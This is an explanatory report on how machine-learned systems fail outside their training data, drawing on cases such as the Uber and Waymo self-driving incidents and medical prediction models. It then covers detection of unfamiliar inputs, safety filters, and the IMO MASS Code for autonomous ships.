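| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
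| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The changing labels did so much harm because the software discarded an object's past positions whenever its label changed. It couldn't calculate a direction of travel from one position, so it assumed by default that unknown objects would stay where they were and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. If it had kept the positions, it could have extended her path across the road regardless of the label. A ship's tracker that started again each time a label switched between "buoy" and "fishing boat" would have the same problem, because DCPA and TCPA both depend on the target's velocity.

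The design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could sometimes predict such a crossing from a person's speed and direction, but only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but a third design choice delayed the brakes. Uber was worried about false alarms, so the software held off braking for one second to check the hazard or let the operator take over. After that, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision entirely. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph. According to the police, the road surface allowed braking at 0.92 g. At that rate the car would have stopped in about 21 metres, and she was about 22 metres away when the one-second delay began. If the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds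 to respond, the car would have hit her at about 19 mph.

Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves. Someone walking beside a bicycle at night may still have been unusual in the training data, which could explain the unstable labels, but the investigators' findings concern the system's design and do not address that possibility. The case is good evidence that a design assumption was wrong, but only weak evidence about extrapolation.

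Uber later simulated the same scene with newer software, which recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time. The test wasn't independent, and it doesn't show which changes made the difference because Uber had altered several parts of the software.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction by a phone as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber resumed testing in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop with two people in the car. Two years later it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles.

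### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported failures at road closures in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

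Waymo said that the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A gap in the training data could explain the first fault. More training images of construction zones would not correct the second, because the software would have recognised the zone and then made a bad decision. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank and did not mention training data.

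The 13 entries happened on only three days. Seven cars running the same software may well all misread the same cones, though seven human drivers probably would not, so the entries are closer to three independent observations than to 13. A fleet of ships steered by one policy would have the same weakness, and one badly marked channel could mislead several of them in a single night.

Waymo took its cars off freeways and updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down near them. It began to return to freeways on 25 June, but the problem came back. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the two that drew the most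 attention. On 5 November three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and the next day a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. A department spokesman told KQED for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets too. It says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. At the end of November, its only remedy for the problem with closed lanes was still to keep the cars off freeways. A second recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers reports that a software update had already fixed that fault.

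It is hard to tell how much the June update helped. The counts are similar, with 13 entries in 38 days before it and 11 incidents in 40 days after it, but we don't know how many closures the cars handled correctly in either period, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the first. The update may have reduced the failure rate considerably and still missed some layouts.

Other recalls involve scenes that drivers seldom meet but usually understand. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. In September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then moved on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Because the cars slowed in both cases, they probably did not miss the hazard entirely. The bus recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, covers only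 software released from 20 August 2025 until the fix in November. This suggests that a software update introduced the fault, rather than a change in the roads.

### How a safer driver can fail where people cope

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) presents the California ban alongside the company's safety figures. Waymo analysed 271 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found 841 fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). A reduction of 841 crashes, or 82%, implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes (0.68 per million miles), compared with about 1,026 (3.8 per million miles) for human drivers.

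Waymo produced that estimate itself, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million miles of driving. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The reduction varied by city, from 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles to only 35 percent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Even an accurate average may therefore be a poor predictor of crash rates in a new city, and especially on a new type of road.

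An average crash rate $r$ adds up the rates in every type of scene, weighted by how common each is:

$$r = \sum_s p_s\, r_s$$

Here $p_s$ is the share of miles driven in scenes of type $s$, and $r_s$ is the crash rate there. Suppose a car has 0.6 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary traffic. One mile in every thousand is in a strange scene, where its rate is 80 per million, about 21 times the human average. Its overall rate is then $0.999 \times 0.6 + 0.001 \times 80 = 0.68$, which matches Waymo's figure and is 82 percent below the human average. Waymo's real rate in strange scenes may be very different, but its overall figure is consistent with one this high.

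Rarer scenes are even harder to assess. If a type of scene makes up one mile in 10,000 and Waymo had no injury crashes in it, 271 million miles of driving would rule out only injury crash rates above about 110 per million miles in such scenes, which is 29 times the human average.

The pattern makes sense given how people and software fail. Many human crashes happen in ordinary traffic, when a driver is drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Software doesn't get drunk, tired or distracted, so it can prevent many crashes in scenes like those it was trained on. But a person who has never seen a particular arrangement of cones still knows what roadworks are and why nobody should drive through them. People do sometimes drive into closed lanes, though, and without a rate for human drivers, the recalls can't establish that Waymo's cars do so more often.

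The freeway incidents don't affect the crash statistics because the cars hit nothing, so crash rates alone would have given the regulator no reason to act. The regulator was reacting to the risk of a crash among construction workers, which could be much worse than the average injury crash.

Crash rates also do little to show engineers what to repair. A fall in the rate might come from better software, quieter roads or a change in where the cars operate. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, notes that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 areas, so freeways may have little effect on the overall rate. The Tempe investigation identified the discarded positions and the one-second wait precisely enough for engineers to change both, but one crash can't show how often the software lost track of a pedestrian without hitting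 anyone. To connect the two kinds of evidence, a company would have to count how often its cars meet each type of scene and how often they handle it properly.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

Researchers can measure how often a medical model fails by running it on thousands of old cases with known answers. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. No hospital used these models on patients, but a commercial product's performance could also vary between hospitals.

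The researchers measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

| Trained on | NIH test images | Mount Sinai test images | Both test sets pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
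| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In the last row, the network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the pooled images but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two sources separately. The pooled score is higher because 34 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2 percent of NIH's. A network can therefore do well on the pooled images by recognising the hospital and rating every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia.

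In the pooled data, 91 percent of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and 80 percent of the others came from NIH. If we draw one image of each kind at random and guess that the one from Mount Sinai shows pneumonia, we are right in 73 percent of draws. In another 25 percent, both images come from the same hospital, and guessing at random gets half of those right. The total proportion correct is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that used only the hospital, and it scored 0.861.

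They also confirmed that a network trained to tell where an image was taken could do so for more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. It used clues such as a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. A network could also distinguish images taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken in its wards without error. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

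To test whether the shortcut caused the inflated scores, Zech and colleagues built training sets in which 5 percent of patients overall had pneumonia, but varied how those cases were split between Mount Sinai and NIH. With equal rates at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled images from the two and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled images and was 0.641 on the Indiana images. Only the split had changed, so this is strong evidence that the hospital's identity inflated the score on the pooled images. The apparent drop in Indiana is less certain because only 39 of the images from there showed pneumonia.

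The network trained on data from both hospitals had the highest score in Indiana, although people often cite the study as a warning against pooling data. Pooling did make the developers' estimate of the network's performance elsewhere unreliable. The score in Indiana was also not good enough for routine use. When Zech and colleagues set the threshold to catch 38 of the 39 pneumonia images, the network also flagged about 2,900 of the 3,768 others.

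Some of the difference between hospitals came from the labels. The labelling software for Mount Sinai counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. The same X-ray could therefore have different correct labels at different hospitals. This is called concept shift, and reading X-rays more accurately would not remove it.

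A model can also lose accuracy on different patients from the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a model for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on the original data and 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution. The second set extended almost a year past the first, but the two overlapped for most of 2020, so the passage of time may explain only part of the drop.

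### A sepsis alarm outside its developer's data

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which supplies medical-records software to many American hospitals, built a model into that software to warn staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis. Unlike the pneumonia networks, this model was in wide use when Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

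Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.63 in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the alarm threshold they examined, the model raised an alarm in 18 percent of stays but flagged only 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis, and would have had no warning for the other 1,709.

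The study convincingly measures the gap but can't fully explain it. Michigan's patients may have differed from those in Epic's training data, which would make this a failure on unfamiliar patients. Two other possible explanations would not. Michigan and Epic may have defined sepsis differently. A sepsis model can also look better than it is if its inputs include treatments that doctors order once they suspect the disease, because it then follows the doctors' judgement instead of warning them.

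Epic revised the model in 2022 and, according to the health news site STAT, advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Local training should bring the model's training data closer to the patients it will be used on. But it also gives each hospital a slightly different model, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence about the next. Each hospital therefore has to test its own model, and retest it when its scanners, records or patients change.

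## Recognising unfamiliar inputs and limiting what a system may do

Testing cannot cover every situation a system will encounter, so engineers add protections that work while the system is running. Some are meant to recognise an unfamiliar input so that the ship can slow down or call for help. Others limit what the software may do, whether or not the input is familiar.

### Four ways to score an input

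An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it is. Developers compute this score for familiar cases held back from training, then use the results to set a threshold. They often choose the level that 5 percent of those cases exceed. In use, any input that scores above the threshold raises an alarm.

The score that takes the least computation is the model's lack of confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that classifiers tend to be less confident on inputs from foreign data sets than on familiar ones. If a policy's confidence in its manoeuvre is usually 99 percent, a drop to 60 percent could trigger an alarm. But this detector would miss the faulty speed reading of 80 knots in the earlier example because of the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved.

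A second score is distance in feature space. The detector stores the features that the network computes for its training examples, then measures how far a new input's features are from them, for instance by the Mahalanobis distance. This avoids the problem with confidence, but the detector can only register differences that the network's features capture. If those features don't reflect hull shape, the detector can't distinguish a barge from a ferry of the same length and speed.

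A third sign of an unfamiliar input is disagreement among several models. Developers train perhaps five networks on the same data from different random starting values. Training on the same data makes the networks agree on familiar inputs, but they may diverge elsewhere. Five models of stopping distance might all predict 0.25 miles at 10 knots but anything from 0.5 to 1.1 miles at 20 knots. However, because the networks share their training data and usually their design, they can also agree on a wrong answer. If all five extrapolate in nearly straight lines, they might predict between 0.73 and 0.77 miles at 20 knots, when the true distance is 1.0 mile.

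The fourth kind of detector flags inputs that are improbable under the training distribution, using a generative model called a density model to estimate the probabilities. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this method can fail completely. They trained density models on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to the animals and vehicles. The method worked in the other direction, as models trained on house numbers assigned lower likelihoods to the CIFAR-10 images.

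The house-number images are smoother and vary less, so they fall near the middle of the range that the CIFAR-10 images cover. When data have many dimensions, the density is high in the middle even though almost no data are there. For 100 independent inputs, each with a bell-shaped distribution, the density is highest where every input equals its average. In a typical case, the squared deviations, measured in standard deviations, add up to about 100, which makes the density lower by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. So if a fault made every sensor report its average value, the density model would give those readings a far higher density than any real encounter.

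A developer can also flag unusually high densities, which would catch the stuck sensors. This check would still miss unfamiliar inputs whose density matches that of ordinary data.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as uncertain

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Yucen Li and colleagues criticise detectors that rely on a classifier's confidence or features. A classifier learns to tell its training classes apart, which doesn't require it to recognise anything else. In their example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of the two if the picture contains a feature that separates cats from dogs.

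The opposite error is also possible, because a familiar input can be ambiguous. A vessel approaching from almost exactly 112.5 degrees off own ship's bow is on the line between crossing and overtaking, so a good policy should be uncertain about which vessel gives way. An alarm might still be useful there, but more training data would not remove the uncertainty, although it might for an unfamiliar input.

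Li and colleagues found that none of the usual remedies they examined removed the mismatch. These included larger models, more data, better uncertainty estimates, combinations of confidence and features, and training on sample outliers. They also found that density models have their own fundamental limits. These findings are a strong argument against treating any of these scores as a general test of novelty, but they do not rule out a detector for a particular hazard, such as a fogged lens, if tests show that the hazard reliably changes the score.

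Another 2022 result concerns detection by any method. Zhen Fang and colleagues (not the group that worked on importance weighting), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm that sees only familiar data can approach the best possible detector as its data grow. They score a detector by

$$R_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}},$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ is its error on familiar inputs, $R_{\text{out}}$ is its error on unfamiliar ones, and $\alpha$ sets how much the second kind matters. They prove that no algorithm can always succeed if the unfamiliar inputs may come from anywhere, including places that overlap with the familiar ones.

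Suppose 2 percent of the training encounters have targets faster than 25 knots. In one new port, all the unfamiliar traffic is faster than that, so the best detector flags fast targets. In another, none of the unfamiliar traffic is that fast, so flagging fast targets only adds false alarms. The training data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm produces the same detector, which cannot be the best for both ports. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be learnable when the possible inputs are suitably restricted. Developers therefore must assume something about what the unfamiliar cases will be like.

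Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss concept shift, as on the river where the inland rules reverse the roles.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 1 encounter in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95 percent of those while raising a false alarm in 5 percent of familiar encounters. Of 100,000 encounters, 100 are unfamiliar and the detector catches 95. The other 99,900 produce 4,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

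$$\frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx \frac{1}{54}.$$

On a ship with 20 encounters a day, the crew would get about one false alarm a day and one real alarm every seven or eight weeks. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent. These figures assume that the detector makes one decision per encounter. If it checked every ten seconds, it would make 120 checks in a 20-minute encounter, and if each check had an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, almost every encounter would trigger at least one. Successive inputs are similar, so fewer encounters would trigger one in practice, but a designer still has to measure false alarms per voyage rather than per input.

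The 95 percent detector in this example is better than most. Researchers usually use AUC to measure how well a detector separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. In OpenOOD v1.5, a 2023 benchmark, one of the stronger methods had an AUC of about 0.96 on images very different from its ImageNet training data, but only about 0.78 on images of objects similar to those in the training data. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves with the same spread, these AUCs imply the following.

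| AUC | False alarms when the detector catches 95% | Share of alarms that are real, at 1 unfamiliar encounter in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 71% | 1 in 750 |
| 0.96 | 20% | 1 in 210 |
| 0.99 | 5% | 1 in 54 |

The low score matters most for ships, because an unfamiliar encounter usually resembles a familiar one. For example, a target that turns the wrong way has an ordinary length, speed and bearing before it turns.

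Whether a false alarm matters depends on the response to it. If an alarm only makes the software check a second sensor, 53 false alarms for each real one may be acceptable. If it makes the ship slow down, a false alarm does more harm, and a stand-on vessel that slows for no reason breaks the rules and may confuse the other vessel. If it calls a person, that person may soon stop taking alarms seriously.

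### Blocking dangerous manoeuvres

An action filter checks each manoeuvre before the ship carries it out, so it does not have to decide whether the situation is new. It usually works in four steps:

1. Predict where each nearby vessel could be over the next few minutes.
2. Simulate own ship's motion for each manoeuvre it could make.
3. Remove every manoeuvre that could bring own ship too close to another vessel.
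4. Let the policy choose from the remaining manoeuvres, or replace its choice with the nearest safe one.

The mask in *Sim2Sea* is a simple filter of this kind. The formulas for DCPA and TCPA are the same at 40 knots as at 12, so a filter that uses them can handle a fast target even if the policy never trained on one.

The protection depends heavily on the first step. In the worked example, six minutes before the collision, the target is 1.7 miles away and moving at 12 knots. If the filter assumes that the target will hold its course and speed, its position six minutes later is a single point. If the filter allows for a course change of up to 10 degrees to either side, the possible positions form an arc about 0.4 miles long. If it allows for a turn in any direction and a speed of up to 15 knots, the target could be anywhere in a disc with a radius of 1.5 miles.

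A filter that uses the single point will allow a turn that becomes dangerous if the target turns too. A filter that uses the disc is much safer, but in dense traffic it may leave own ship with no permitted manoeuvre. Designers therefore tend to assume that other vessels will behave fairly reasonably, and the filter's guarantee no longer holds when one does not. The policy's training probably didn't cover such behaviour either, so the policy and the filter can fail together.

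Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, extend the filter from collisions to the COLREGs. They write the rules in temporal logic, the kind of formal language that Müller and colleagues used to search for breaches. A chart of possible states records which rule applies and which takes priority. The software predicts where the vessels could go and uses those predictions to identify the manoeuvres that comply. The learned policy may choose only among these, during and after training. In simulations of critical encounters, this policy always complied with the formal rules, never collided and usually reached its goal. Policies without the filter often broke the rules and collided, even when the reward included rule compliance.

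This is a much stronger result than a high score on a test set, because the proof covers encounters that nobody tested. It holds under four assumptions:

- **The rules.** The formal version has to match what the COLREGs require. They give few numbers, so another expert could draw the limits elsewhere.
- **The motion.** Both vessels have to move as the models predict. A current stronger than the model allows could carry own ship out of its predicted path.
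- **The sensors.** The software needs correct positions and speeds, and it cannot avoid a boat that it has not detected.
- **The setting.** The proof is for power-driven vessels on the open sea. It does not cover fog, narrow channels or fishing fleets.

With more traffic, duties can also conflict. In the earlier example with an overtaking ship on the starboard quarter, a filter that enforced every duty would reject every manoeuvre. The designer then has to decide which duty to set aside, and the proof covers only the conflicts the designer anticipated.

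### Weighing how far to trust the sensors

To avoid collisions, most ships use a tracker, often a Kalman filter, which combines successive sensor readings into an estimate of each target's position and speed, along with a figure for how uncertain the estimate is. That figure can be wrong. A tracker might report a standard error of 20 metres when the true one is 60. A safety margin of three reported standard errors would then be 60 metres, and about a third of the errors would exceed it, instead of the expected 0.3 percent.

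Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, address this problem for small uncrewed vessels. They compute a trust factor by comparing the tracker's uncertainty estimates with statistics of its actual errors. During reinforcement learning, they give samples with a low trust factor less weight, so the policy learns less from encounters in which the tracker was misleading.

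They also use an action filter, in the form of a control barrier function. The basic idea is to choose a quantity $h$ that is positive while the vessel is safe, and to require

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\kappa h$$

for some constant $\kappa$. Let $h$ be the range to the target minus a safe distance of half a mile, and let $\kappa$ be 10 per hour. At a range of 2.5 miles, $h$ is 2 and the vessels may close at up to 20 knots. At 1.5 miles the limit is 10 knots, and it falls to zero at half a mile, so the vessel never gets closer than that if it can always obey the limit. When the policy's command breaks the condition, the software looks for the smallest correction that satisfies it.

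A real vessel cannot change speed or direction instantly, so the barrier in Zhang, Chai and colleagues' study is more complex. It uses the relative velocity of the two vessels, widens the danger area when tracking is less certain, and allows for the controlled vessel's ability to recover by braking or turning. The correction also favours a turn to starboard in head-on encounters and in crossings where the controlled vessel must give way. Unlike in Krasowski and Althoff's method, this is only a preference, so the vessel can depart from it to stay safe.

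In a direct test of extrapolation, the policy succeeded in 82.0 percent of simulations with ten target ships, which was more ships than it had trained with. The rest failed even though conditions were easier than at sea, with each target moving in a straight line at constant speed and measurement errors following bell-shaped distributions. The method also does not help with a boat that no sensor has detected, because the tracker has no estimate of that boat to treat as unreliable.

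### Keeping the ship inside its limits

If designers know which conditions a system can handle, they can forbid it to operate in others. Such limits are central to the International Maritime Organization's voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The organisation's Maritime Safety Committee adopted it in May 2026.

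The Code sets limits at two levels. The operational envelope describes what the whole ship can do, including where it may sail, in what weather and traffic, and how people and software share the work. Each system has its own operational design domain, with limits such as a maximum wind speed and wave height. If glare blinds a camera, the camera system is outside its domain, but the ship may still be inside its envelope if the radar is enough to navigate safely. The Code calls this a degraded state.

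Each system should be able to detect whether it is inside its domain. This is easier than detecting novelty in general, because the designer has named the conditions and instruments can measure many of them. For example, the MASS Code suggests a limit on the number of ships within six nautical miles and lets the designer choose the number. If a policy was trained with at most three other ships, the designer could set the limit at three. Software can count ships, although it will miss small boats that its sensors cannot detect.

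Such limits allow any new combination of familiar values, as does the simplest method that Zhu and Burer compared. A ship may be within each of its limits for wind, visibility and traffic even though the policy never trained on strong wind and dense traffic together. Limits on the surroundings also do not cover how other vessels behave, and the Code does not require the designer to show that the limits match a learned system's training data.

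### Somewhere safe to go

A system that detects it has left its limits also needs a defined response. The MASS Code requires at least one fallback state, which the ship enters when it cannot stay inside its operational envelope. Designers must define in advance how the ship enters and leaves this state, be able to test it, and show that it keeps the situation from getting worse. If the risk assessment calls for it, more than one independent fallback should be available at any time. The ship should alert its operators when it enters a fallback state, and a contingency plan applies if the fallback fails.

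Finding a good fallback is harder at sea than on a road, where a car can often pull over. The ship in the earlier stopping example needs 0.36 miles to stop from 12 knots, and it then drifts with the wind and current. A ship stopped in a traffic lane is also an obstacle. The research boat on Lake Erie was holding its position when the motor boat ran over it. Under the Code, a crewless ship should be able to anchor during a fallback, but anchoring keeps a ship in place only where the water is shallow enough.

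The right fallback also depends on the cause. A ship that has lost its link to shore but can still detect traffic may be safest continuing to open water, while one whose radar has failed may have to slow down and sound a warning. If the fallback uses the same learned perception as the policy, one unfamiliar image can make both fail, which is a good reason for the Code to emphasise independence.

### What the Code requires of learned software

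IMO announced the Code as a way to integrate "AI-enabled" ships into world shipping, but the Code itself does not mention machine learning, artificial intelligence or training data. It is technology-neutral by design, so the same provisions cover a neural network and a hand-written rule. Several of them would be demanding for a learned policy:

- **Testing.** The test plan should cover incorrect and unexpected inputs, and simulation may not replace full-scale trials.
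- **Explanation.** Software should be transparent and explainable in all its decision-making, with data sources that an auditor can check.
- **Updates.** Major changes to software can require another survey of the ship, which might include retraining a policy.
- **Records.** The ship must keep its logs for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions.

The last provision would help investigators establish what the software had received and decided, which nobody could do in the collision investigations. The other provisions leave much to the national authority that approves the ship. The MASS Code does not define how unexpected a test input should be or set a test for whether a policy with millions of parameters is explainable. Its neutrality about methods means the rules will not go out of date when methods change, but an authority with little experience of machine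 learning may not think to ask which encounters the training data lacked.

The Code also would not have covered the small uncrewed boats in those investigations. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026), the Code is for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, though IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller vessels as far as practicable.

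### Handing over to a person takes time

The MASS Code keeps a human master responsible for every ship, although DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) notes that the master may be ashore. Crew and remote operators should always be prepared to take over, and the ship should give them "ample time" to understand the situation. COLREGs Rule 8 uses the same phrase for action to avoid a collision, but neither text defines it in minutes.

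An operator can take control immediately by pressing a button, but needs longer to understand the situation. They have to notice the alarm, find each vessel on the display, and work out which must give way, which may depend on how the encounter began. They also need to know what the software has already done, because another ship may be responding to it.

Suppose an alarm sounds six minutes before the collision in the worked encounter. If the operator takes three minutes to understand the situation and then makes a 30-degree turn, the ships pass only 0.22 miles (about 400 metres) apart, half the distance an immediate turn would give. The delay would be longer for an operator watching several ships, and longer still after weeks of false alarms.

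An early alarm would solve much of this. The Code lists an alert for when an important system is about to leave its domain, which is feasible for forecast fog or a busy strait on the chart, but not for a fishing boat that turns suddenly. The ship has to handle sudden events by itself until somebody is ready to take over, so its fallback must do more than call for help.

In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a legal analysis of the draft code, Friedman (2026) argues that requiring human oversight seems to contradict the idea of an autonomous ship. The adopted definition allows both, because a function counts as autonomous if it determines its own actions under specified conditions, even if a person is standing by. But the tension Friedman identifies is real in practice, because the less a person has to do, the harder it is to stay ready to take over,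 and a ship that needs somebody constantly ready saves little labour.

One plan avoids part of the difficulty by limiting when the bridge may be empty. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reports that the classification society ABS, the shipowner Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the navigation company Avikus agreed in June 2026 to study the idea for a very large ore carrier. The crew would stay on board but could leave the bridge unattended in specific low-risk conditions, such as an open-ocean passage. Polaris will study real crew operations to measure how quickly people respond, which could provide a figure for "ample time" on one type of ship.

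The open ocean is a sensible place to start because encounters are few, land is far away, and a large ship may be visible on radar at 12 miles. If two ships are closing at 24 knots, that gives the crew half an hour to return to the bridge. But if radar detects a sailing yacht only at 2 miles and the vessels are closing at 20 knots, the crew has six minutes. The COLREGs also require a proper lookout by sight and hearing at all times, so the partners will have to show that cameras and microphones can meet that duty, or that somebody elsewhere on the ship can. The agreement covers only a concept study, which will produce a technical publication.

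### From voluntary to binding rules

The current Code is partly a trial for a binding one. IMO plans to develop the mandatory version from 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. DNV says 2032 is the earliest date and reports that the committee may revisit the timetable.

Before then, IMO intends to collect evidence in what it calls an experience-building phase. Its Maritime Safety Committee is due to work on a framework for this phase at its next session, from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). So as of early December, the committee has not decided what ships will have to report.

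According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), Japan suggested a standard feedback form, and several delegations wanted standardised data based on operating experience. For learned systems, the most useful entries would be every departure from a system's operating limits and the detailed takeover records that operators now rarely publish.

Some delegations also warned against putting the 2030 date ahead of the quality of the rules. That risk exists because IMO can adopt the binding Code before the experience-building phase is complete, as DNV points out.
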